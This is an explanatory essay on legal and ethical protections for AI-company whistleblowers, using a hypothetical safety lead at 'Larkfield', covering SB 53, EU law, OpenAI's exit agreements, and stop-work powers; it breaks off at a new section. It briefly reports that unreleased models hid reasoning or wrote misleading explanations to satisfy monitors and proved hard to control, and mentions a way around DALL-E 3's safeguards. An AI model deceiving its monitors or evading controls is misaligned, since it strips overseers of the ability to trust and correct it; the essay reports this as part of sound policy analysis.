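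The draft would create new federal duties, so more conduct would count as a violation. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) lists duties to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo outside audits twice a year. Auditors could ask to speak to staff and see unredacted records. But section 113 does not name auditors among the people who may receive a protected report, so it is unclear whether a safety lead who approaches one on her own initiative would be protected.

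Section 121 would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years unless Congress renewed it. It defines development as everything before release, including deciding whether a model is safe enough, and leaves general state laws alone. A company might argue that the section overrides SB 53's protection for someone who reports a dangerous training run. If a court agreed, safety staff in California would no longer have a clear right to report some dangers that break no law, and any right they still had would be doubtful.

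Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the rules for frontier developers went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, and that no part of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September. According to Lau and colleagues, by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only less strict state laws. That change would make California less likely to lose its protections.

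### European law

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, by contrast, protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. A report must still concern a suspected breach, but this includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as well as conduct that violates one.

That requirement matters less in Europe because the AI Act makes more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. If Larkfield offered its model in Europe without adequate safeguards, the launch itself might violate the Act. The safety lead and the consultant would then be disagreeing partly about whether Larkfield had obeyed the law.

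The directive covers employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders and directors. If they have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, they may report it to an authority without telling the employer first. The authority must normally tell them within three months what it has done or plans to do. If the employer dismisses someone who has reported, the law presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify the dismissal. A confidentiality agreement does not make the person liable if they had reasonable grounds to think the report was necessary to reveal the breach.

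The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office through a secure inbox. The safety lead could use it from San Francisco. But European employment protections would probably not help her if Larkfield dismissed her there, so anonymity would be her main defence. Because only about thirty people have seen the test results, Larkfield might still guess who sent them.

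### The safety lead's options

The table assumes that the safety lead still works at Larkfield and that the launch breaks no American law.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does it protect her warning? | Who may receive it | What she could do if Larkfield dismissed her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Probably, if the danger meets the act's definition of catastrophe | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Sue, and ask for a quick court order |
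| S. 1792 | Not passed | Probably | Federal authorities, Congress, managers, some colleagues | Complain to the Labor Department, then sue for her job and double back pay |
| Section 113 of the House draft | Not passed | Unclear | Much the same as S. 1792 | Much the same as S. 1792 |
| EU directive | In force | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | National authorities, the AI Office, an internal channel | Little in San Francisco; in an EU office, challenge the dismissal and make Larkfield justify it |

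Today her best option is to tell California's attorney general. She should report before the release, keep proof of the date and send only the results the official needs. A contractor who had run the same tests would be in a much worse position, because SB 53 covers only employees. Both federal proposals would protect the contractor against retaliation, though section 113 might not cover a danger that breaks no law.

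### Are the triggers too vague?

Employers object that they cannot tell in advance which reports a phrase like "substantial and specific danger" protects. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal whistleblower law has used this phrase for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

In 2004 the Interior Department dismissed Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, after she told a newspaper that too few officers were patrolling parks and roads around Washington. A federal appeals court later said that such warnings should be judged by how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. Chambers won her job back in 2011.

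The safety lead has a strong case on all three counts, because the launch is three weeks away and carries a 5 per cent chance of thousands of deaths soon afterwards. A researcher who fears that some future model will escape human control would find it harder to show that the harm was likely or near, even though it could be far worse. The test is therefore workable for warnings about a particular model that are backed by test results, but much less predictable for warnings about where the whole field is heading. The years that Chambers waited suggest that an employee may suffer more from this uncertainty than the employer does.

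California's numerical threshold is more precise about size, but it excludes real dangers below it. Lawmakers could instead list some findings that always qualify, such as a model crossing a danger threshold in the company's own safety framework. The general phrase could then cover the rest.

### How many people should have the right to report?

A narrow law, which protects only reports by safety staff, has some merit. Suppose that eight of the thirty people who saw Larkfield's results work on safety. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of making a mistaken report, limiting the right to those eight reduces the chance of at least one such report from 79 to 34 per cent. If a report would be justified and each person has a 20 per cent chance of making it, the same limit reduces the chance that somebody does from nearly 100 to 83 per cent. On these figures, the narrow law reduces the chance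 of a false alarm by much more than it reduces the chance of a justified report.

But a false alarm in a sealed report takes some of an official's time and some of Larkfield's, while a missed warning could lead to thousands of deaths. Eight colleagues on one team may also share a manager and the same blind spots, so they might all miss the same danger. And a company can influence who counts as a covered employee by changing job descriptions or giving dangerous tests to contractors. For confidential reports, the case for covering everyone who has seen the evidence is therefore stronger than the case for covering a small group.

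### What would it cost employers?

A company may hesitate to dismiss an incompetent employee who has recently made a report, because it would have to document its reasons and perhaps defend them in court. SB 53 reduces this problem by allowing discipline for unrelated conduct even while a temporary court order is in force.

The direct cost to a large developer would be small. Suppose the safety lead earns $600,000 a year and spends 18 months out of work. Her lost pay is $900,000, and doubling it makes $1.8 million, which is less than 0.1 per cent of Larkfield's yearly revenue. A company facing a $1 billion delay might even think that worth paying to silence her, although the authorities would already have her report.

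Smaller employers have a better complaint, because Section 113 applies to nearly any business that pays workers and defines AI to include software that uses machine learning in any part. A ten-person clinic whose scheduling program uses machine learning could face the same procedures as Larkfield. Congress could exempt small firms that only use AI, but their workers would then have only the old patchwork of laws to protect them.

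### Can officials judge the danger and act on it?

The safety lead's report would need a reader who understands it, and Senate staff may be poorly placed to help. According to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026), they can use three basic chat services but not the more advanced tools that carry out tasks on their own. The restriction is mainly meant to protect Senate data. Staff don't need a coding agent to read a test report on biological weapons, but those who have never used such systems will find it harder to assess a warning about what one might do.

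Other recipients have more expertise. The federal government has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation that tests models, and California's attorney general can send it a report. In November 2026, House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus that plans to call on contacts in industry and the intelligence community when something goes wrong, according to Lau and colleagues. A law could do more by naming one technical office to receive reports and giving it a deadline, since the safety lead has only three weeks and a report sent to the wrong office could sit there that long.

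Even an expert official may lack the power to stop the launch. If Larkfield has broken its own safety framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a thousandth of what a delay would cost. If the launch is lawful, SB 53 provides no penalty. The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue ($60 million for Larkfield).

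The federal government can act quickly without a special AI law. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Lau and colleagues. It rescinded the controls by the end of the month, after members of Congress from both parties questioned their legal basis. An official who believed the safety lead might try something similar but could not be sure of succeeding. In November, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for the government to have explicit authority to halt the deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks.

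## The case for warning the public

An official who receives the safety lead's report may lack the power to stop the launch, or may agree with Larkfield's directors that the danger is small. Supporters of the fifth position think the safety lead should then be free to tell independent experts, journalists and the public. The people who might die in an attack have no vote at Larkfield, and they can't object to a danger that nobody has told them about. Publicity can also put pressure on Larkfield where officials can do little, because the company needs its customers, staff and investors, and they are free to leave.

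American law gives her little help with this. The First Amendment restrains the government, so it gives her no general right to criticise a private employer and keep her job. What she may say after leaving depends largely on the agreements she has signed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, obtained the agreement. According to her account in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, it lasted for life and barred people from even admitting that it existed. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or had signed the agreement.

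OpenAI pressured departing employees through equity they had already earned. Its termination letter told anyone with vested units, the company's form of equity, to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. Former employees remained bound by their ordinary confidentiality agreements whether or not they signed, so the extra promise mainly protected OpenAI's reputation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. The year before, he had urged Sam Altman to spend more time and resources on safety. By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. To keep his equity, Kokotajlo had to sign an agreement limiting what he could say about the company. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity, which he put at about 85 per cent of the family's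 wealth. He told OpenAI he couldn't sign because he thought the policy was unethical.

Vox published its first report on 17 May. The next day, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Altman said that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he had not known about it. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Vox had more documents within days, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. He may have signed without reading closely, but the signatures made it harder to believe that he had not known.

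On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove the non-disparagement terms from its standard papers and not to enforce them. It also released former employees who had already agreed to those terms, unless the obligation was mutual.

Within a week, publicity had achieved for Kokotajlo's colleagues what his private refusal had not. That is good evidence for the fifth position, but the case involved a contract, which anyone can read and judge for fairness. Few people can tell from test results about biological weapons whether a model is safe.

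### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", the open letter whose complaint about whistleblower law came up earlier. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested financial benefits.
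2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risks with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let these people raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

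Under the fourth principle, employees should remain free to go to the public until their company has an adequate anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Once that process exists, they should try it first. They should never release more confidential information than necessary.

Larkfield has the anonymous internal channel that California's SB 53 requires, and the state's attorney general has a hotline. But Larkfield offers no anonymous route to an independent organisation, so by the letter's standard the safety lead could go public today. If Larkfield created such a route tomorrow, she would have to use it first. Her launch is three weeks away, and the letter doesn't specify how long she must wait before concluding that the route has failed.

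Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the spirit of the letter was sensible but called the disclosure policy "obviously crazy". He thought it would let safety staff reveal secrets whenever they judged that they should. He argued that AI companies had long tolerated employees who talked publicly about catastrophe, on the understanding that they kept confidential information to themselves. If employees broke that trust, he said, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. He would have accepted a narrower right to discuss risks without revealing confidential information.

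Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes OpenAI as replying that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. OpenAI also created an anonymous hotline for staff, which meets part of the second principle but doesn't address the fourth.

### When is it right to go public?

Richard De George, a philosopher of business, proposed the best-known test for when an employee may go public in the 1980s, partly in response to the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. In his view, an employee may do so if the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public, and if the employee has reported the danger to a superior, got no effective response, and then exhausted the internal procedures, up to the board if possible.

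Going public becomes a duty if two more conditions hold. The employee must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer. They must also have good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success must be worth the personal risk.

The safety lead has told the chief executive and the directors, who voted against her. It is less clear that the launch "will" do serious harm, since she thinks it probably won't. But if an attack would kill 2,000 people, a 5 per cent chance of it amounts to 100 expected deaths, which most people would call serious. De George would therefore permit her to speak out, but he would probably not require it, because an impartial observer might side with the consultant and a competitor may release a similar model within months whatever she does.

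Michael Davis, another philosopher, argued in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996) that this test is wrong about the basis of the duty. People are seldom morally required to ruin themselves to help strangers when they are only bystanders, yet whistleblowers often lose their careers, and they rarely prevent the harm. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, testified about it after seven astronauts had died. Davis thought Boisjoly had a duty to testify even though it could not save them, because otherwise he would have been part of his company's attempt to hide what had happened.

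Davis therefore based the duty on complicity. A person must reveal what they learned through their work for a legitimate organisation they joined voluntarily, if they believe that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

Larkfield will base its launch partly on the safety lead's tests. If releasing the model is seriously wrong, Davis would require her to speak even if nobody listens and a rival releases the same thing in the spring, but De George would excuse her then. Their positions reverse for an accountant who has never worked on the model but comes across the results. If the evidence were overwhelming and a newspaper story would stop the launch, De George would require the accountant to speak, but Davis would not, because the accountant's work contributes nothing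 to the release.

Davis explains better than De George why the safety lead might feel unable to stay silent, but his test is harder to apply before she acts because she can't know whether her belief is true. If the consultant is right, Larkfield may be doing nothing wrong, in which case she has no duty to disclose. De George's test depends on her evidence and her chances of success, which she can assess in advance. Davis also accepts disclosure to a suitable representative of the public, so a confidential report to California's attorney general might meet his test. The ethical case for going to a newspaper is strongest after she has made that report and it has produced no result.

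### How insiders have spoken

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, came close to following De George's steps. In December 2023 he reported what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, and took it down after Microsoft's lawyers told him to. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, and published both letters.

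Jones disclosed specific failures. Copilot Designer, Microsoft's version of the tool, produced violent and sexualised pictures, sometimes in response to innocent requests such as "car accident". Microsoft replied that the technique he had first reported did not get past its filters, and that it had internal channels for such concerns. Soon after the press reported the requests he had described, Microsoft also blocked several of them. The product was already on sale, so a journalist could check Jones's claims by typing in the same words, and Jones didn't need to reveal any secrets.

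Most later warnings have been about models or plans that outsiders can't examine. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes a wave of them in February 2026, some from people who resigned in protest. In July, senior figures added a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, a Greek news report, lists Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division among the signatories. They wrote that industry, government and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with emerging risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. The statement revealed no secrets, and because some signatories ran the companies, it was closer to a request for outside help than to a warning against an employer.

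Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation in September 2026 set off the public dispute, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". He thought their safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake.

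Coxon disclosed no test results and named no dangerous model. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would. His most newsworthy claim was about what his colleagues believed. In a post quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he wrote that executives and senior researchers chose careful words in the press, but that he heard "the same people express fear privately".

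Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer the Associated Press. But Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, which is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" for aligning systems far more capable than people. His reply, made while he still worked at Anthropic, confirmed part of what Coxon had said about private beliefs.

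That same week Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. According to The Irish Times, it aims to help workers at AI companies press for stronger safeguards and hold their employers to their safety commitments. It too disclosed no secrets. Acting as a group makes it harder for a company to single anyone out, but gives members only limited legal protection. American labour law protects many employees who act together over their working conditions, but a product's danger to the public usually doesn't count as a working condition, and managers generally aren't covered. No company is known to have answered the coalition directly, but Altman told staff that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

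The most alarming account so far comes from anonymous sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that internal tests had shown these models to be difficult or impossible to control. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether to keep such models for internal use or stop training new ones, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

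These accounts revealed more than Coxon had, but they gave no test scores and didn't identify any model clearly enough for an outsider to check the claims. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had delayed training of a recent model to improve security. As reported, neither company disputed the account of the tests. Anthropic's point also shows a weakness in rules that apply only to releases, since an uncontrollable model could do damage from inside the company that built it.

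### Too little detail or too much

Platformer found the 2024 warnings short on detail. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. That complaint was detailed enough to investigate, and it turned out to be largely right. Microsoft first denied it, but later acknowledged that it had tried an early version of the model in India before the two companies' joint safety board had reviewed it.

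A warning without details can still be evidence if people seldom give one when there is no danger. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Larkfield's new model is seriously dangerous. Suppose also that the chance of a safety lead resigning in public protest is 30 per cent if the model is dangerous and 3 per cent if it is not. Her resignation should raise the outsider's estimate to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.027), or about 53 per cent. If the chance of her resigning over a model that is not dangerous were 20 per cent instead, the estimate should rise only to about 14 per cent.

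Coxon warned about the whole industry, and he might well have done so whatever Anthropic's latest model was like, so his warning is weak evidence about that model. He left two months before his Anthropic equity vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic equity is evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right.

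The opposite danger is that a detailed warning helps attackers or competitors. Much depends on which details the safety lead chooses.

| What she reveals | What outsiders could do with it | Help to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Her opinion that the model is dangerous | Judge her honesty and experience | None |
| The five-to-two vote and the directors' conflicting risk estimates | Question the directors and ask Larkfield to confirm or deny it | Very little |
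| A summary of how much the model helped untrained people | Compare it with other models and demand an independent test | Some, because it shows that the model is worth misusing |
| The questions she asked and the model's full answers | Repeat the tests | Potentially great |

If she revealed the vote and the estimates, a journalist would have something to verify, though Larkfield could still sue her. If she needed to prove more, she could show the full results to an independent expert who would keep them secret and say publicly whether her warning was sound. That would answer most of Achiam's worry about dangerous information, but not the one about trust.

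Anonymity creates a similar trade-off. It protects people at a time when OpenAI has just dismissed three safety employees, but nobody can question an anonymous source about what they saw. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the dismissals led twenty House Democrats to ask Altman to protect whistleblowers. After the November report, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The employees could hardly testify publicly without a law protecting their jobs.

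### Leaving or staying

Resignation draws attention, but it removes the dissenter from the company's decisions. If the safety lead leaves Larkfield, her successor may be less worried, and the chief executive loses his best-informed ally for the next vote. She also loses access to new test results, so her public warnings will gradually go out of date. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, even though they would have fought it hardest. But managers listen to them partly because they might leave.

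The Irish Times reported that when Mishkin announced the coalition on social media, she encouraged AI workers who stayed to ask how to use their "leverage in staying". Hubinger's example suggests that a senior employee can sometimes say in public nearly everything that Coxon said and keep his job. But a junior employee may have less freedom to speak, and Hubinger was agreeing with a general fear rather than opposing a particular launch.

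The argument for staying could also justify staying indefinitely, because someone can always reason that a less careful person would take the job, just as each company reasons that a less careful rival would take the lead. The safety lead could set a limit by writing down beforehand what would make her leave, such as a second launch over her objection. She has more influence over the present launch from inside the company, at least until the three weeks are up. SB 53 also may not protect her once she has left, which is another reason to wait.

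### When European law protects public disclosure

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects some people who go straight to the public, which SB 53 does not. The person must still reasonably suspect a breach of a law such as the AI Act, and one of these further conditions must hold:

- The person has already reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months and up to six in justified cases.
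- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

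If the safety lead worked in Larkfield's Paris office, she would have to argue that the danger was imminent, because the launch is three weeks away and an answer could take three months. The launch date and the possible deaths would support her argument, but Larkfield would cite its consultant's estimate. She may reveal only the secrets she reasonably thinks are necessary to show the breach, so she could probably justify publishing a summary of her results but would struggle to justify publishing the model's answers about weapons.

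A general warning like Coxon's would probably not qualify, because it alleged no specific breach. The people who spoke to Mills might also have trouble qualifying, even in Europe. The AI Act's duties mainly cover models that a company has placed on the European market, so a company that keeps a dangerous model in-house may not be breaching the Act.

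## The case for letting insiders stop a system

Larkfield can still release its model while officials or the public debate an insider's warning. Supporters of the sixth position want someone who sees the danger to be able to stop the system first and argue afterwards. Several dangerous industries already let workers do this, but they give permission in advance. The case for letting an insider act without permission is much weaker.

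### Refusing, halting and disabling

The safety lead could refuse to prepare the launch, but that would stop only her own work. If Larkfield had given her stop-work authority, she could require her colleagues to stop too. Without it, she could still use her password to shut down the servers, but she would be disabling the system against her employer's wishes.

The consequences also depend on what she stops.

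| What stops | How to undo it | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Restart from the last saved copy | Idle computers and lost time |
| A release | Release the model later | Lost sales, and perhaps a lost lead over competitors |
| A service already in use | Switch it back on, usually within hours | Customers who rely on it go without |
| The model itself, by deleting every copy of its weights | Train it again from the beginning | The whole cost of training, and evidence that investigators may need |

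Deleting a model is the hardest of these to justify, because a stored copy is dangerous only if someone steals or restarts it. Releasing a model can be even harder to undo, because a company that publishes the weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

### How other industries grant the power to stop

An aircraft's captain has the broadest power. The federal rule in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the captain "directly responsible for" the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may also break the flight rules. AOPA's *Who's the boss*, an article from a pilots' association, points out that the captain gets this permission in advance and can't pass the blame to anyone else. The captain is trained, was chosen by the airline, and would usually die in a crash too, while the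 safety lead is trained but shares little of the danger.

Offshore drilling companies have to give a narrower power to many more people. Under eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, everyone on the facility, including contractors, must have the authority to stop work "without fear of reprisal" when it creates an imminent danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job makes sure it stops in an orderly way. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013), a rule from the federal offshore safety regulator, introduced the requirement three years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers.

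Even a new worker can halt drilling, but each facility has one person with "ultimate work authority" who decides when to restart it. That person must first conclude that the imminent danger has passed or never existed, and must record the decision in writing.

American rules set safety limits for each nuclear reactor. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission. Engineers and regulators settle the limits beforehand, so nobody in the control room has to convince others that an accident is likely before shutting the reactor down.

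Most other American workers can only refuse. Under a Labor Department rule, 29 CFR 1977.12, an employer may not punish someone for refusing a task if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury and there is no time to bring in the authorities. The worker must also, where possible, have asked the employer to fix the problem. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1980, in a case about two Whirlpool workers who had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. The rule protects people who fear for their own safety at work, so it would not protect the safety lead for refusing out of fear for strangers.

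Larkfield could copy the offshore rule, but the word "imminent" would be hard to apply in some cases. A model that is breaking out of its test environment is clearly an imminent danger, but it is doubtful whether the word covers a model due for release in three weeks that might help someone carry out an attack months after that. A limit like those for reactors would suit this second danger better. Larkfield could decide before testing how much help towards a biological weapon is too much, and any result above that level would stop the launch automatically.

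### Challenger and NASA's technical authority

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the rockets' joints. They wanted to wait for at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature for which they had flight data.

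NASA's managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. One Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch without giving the engineers a vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so his superior in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

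McDonald's refusal to sign kept his name off the decision but did not delay the launch. A presidential commission later found that the NASA officials who gave final approval had not known that Thiokol's engineers objected. The safety lead's refusal could be just as ineffective if she declined to sign Larkfield's safety report.

NASA set up a new safety office after Challenger, but seven more astronauts died when the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. Investigators found that the safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money and lacked real authority. They recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for costs or schedules. NASA adopted a version in which senior engineering and safety officials report outside the programme they check.

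These officials can object, but they do not have a veto. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officials did not contest the decision further, partly because the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery landed safely in July.

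Unlike in 1986, the person at the top had heard the objection and took responsibility for rejecting it. That reform would help most at an AI company where managers keep bad news from the board. It would change less at Larkfield, where the directors have already heard the safety lead and voted against her.

### Who can halt a model today

The leading AI companies' published policies give senior people the power to halt a system. At OpenAI, the leadership and the foundation's safety committee can each hold back a release. OpenAI also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical", the highest danger level in its safety framework, even if the company has no plans to release the model. Leaders can therefore also halt training, as they did for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was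 then rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

OpenAI has since made it quicker to carry out an order to stop. In November 2026 it announced Control Room, described on its *Safety* page as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, the system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. It works through the shared computing infrastructure, so each research team doesn't have to build its own off switch. ITHome does not report who may give the command. If only executives can, most of the delay will come from finding and persuading one.

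Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI. The policy also created a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties under the 2025 version included approving training and release decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the automatic pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw little sense in making such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, relies on risk reports, some of which go to external reviewers.

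The change makes it harder for an insider to argue for a pause. Under the old rule, she could demand one by showing that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, but now she has to persuade someone that a pause is wise.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to the company's governance bodies. None of the three companies appears to let a junior employee halt a training run or a release on her own authority. In practice, an engineer on duty can presumably stop a malfunctioning run, but that is different from stopping one that is going as managers intended.

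### Disabling a system without permission

An insider who shuts down a system without authority may commit a federal crime, even without deleting anything. Under 18 U.S.C. 1030, "damage" includes making a system or its data unavailable. In *United States v. Shahulhameed* (2015), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a conviction under that law on a charge that also required at least $5,000 of damage within a year. Larkfield earns $2 billion a year, or about $63 a second. If the safety lead took all its existing services offline, lost revenue alone would pass $5,000 in about 80 seconds.

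The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* gives her little protection. The court held that people who misuse information they are allowed to see do not "exceed authorized access", but exceeding authorized access is a separate offence from causing damage.

Courts can imprison insiders who disable their employer's systems, as happened to Davis Lu, a software developer at an Ohio company that reduced his responsibilities in 2018. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, he sabotaged the company's network and set up code that would lock everyone out if the company ever disabled his account. The company disabled it in September 2019, and the lockout affected thousands of users worldwide. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In March 2025, a jury convicted Lu of intentionally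 damaging protected computers. The Department of Justice put the maximum penalty at ten years, and he received four years in prison and three years of supervised release.

Lu acted out of a grievance, hid what he was doing and deleted data. A safety lead who shut down one model, told the directors at once and left the weights intact would be a far more sympathetic defendant. A prosecutor might decline to charge her, and a judge might give her a much shorter sentence. Her reasons would not make her innocent, though, because the offence requires intent to cause damage but not a bad motive. The maximum sentence also rises with the harm, up to life in prison for someone who recklessly causes a death this way.

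She could try to argue necessity, the defence that she broke the law to prevent something worse. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has required four things of a defendant:

- she chose the lesser of two evils;
- she acted to prevent imminent harm;
- she reasonably expected her act to prevent it;
- she had no legal alternative.

The safety lead might satisfy the first of these if a jury believed her estimate. The others would be hard to satisfy because an attack might never come, Larkfield could restart the servers the same day, and California's attorney general would have accepted her report. In 1991 the court refused the defence to protesters who had disrupted a tax office over American aid to El Salvador, partly because they could have lobbied Congress instead. The Supreme Court has since called it an open question whether federal courts can recognise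 the defence when Congress has not written it into a law.

State courts are occasionally more open to a necessity defense. Ken Ward, a climate activist, closed a valve on an oil pipeline in Washington State in 2016. A state appeals court overturned his conviction three years later because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity to the jury. The ruling gave him only the chance to make that argument at a new trial.

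An insider who shut down a model would have a better defence if it were attacking a hospital's computers and no manager answered the phone. The harm would already be under way, a shutdown would probably end it, and there would be no time to report it first. A strict prosecutor could still bring charges, so companies should give staff clear permission to shut systems down in such cases.

Larkfield could also sue her for breach of contract, breach of her duty of loyalty and damage to its computers. Paying even a small part of the $1 billion cost of a delay would bankrupt her. Courts are still working out which losses a company can recover under the computer-crime statute. According to IP Update, a federal appeals court addressed the question in January 2026, in a dispute between two pest-control companies.

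### If the board has forbidden a shutdown

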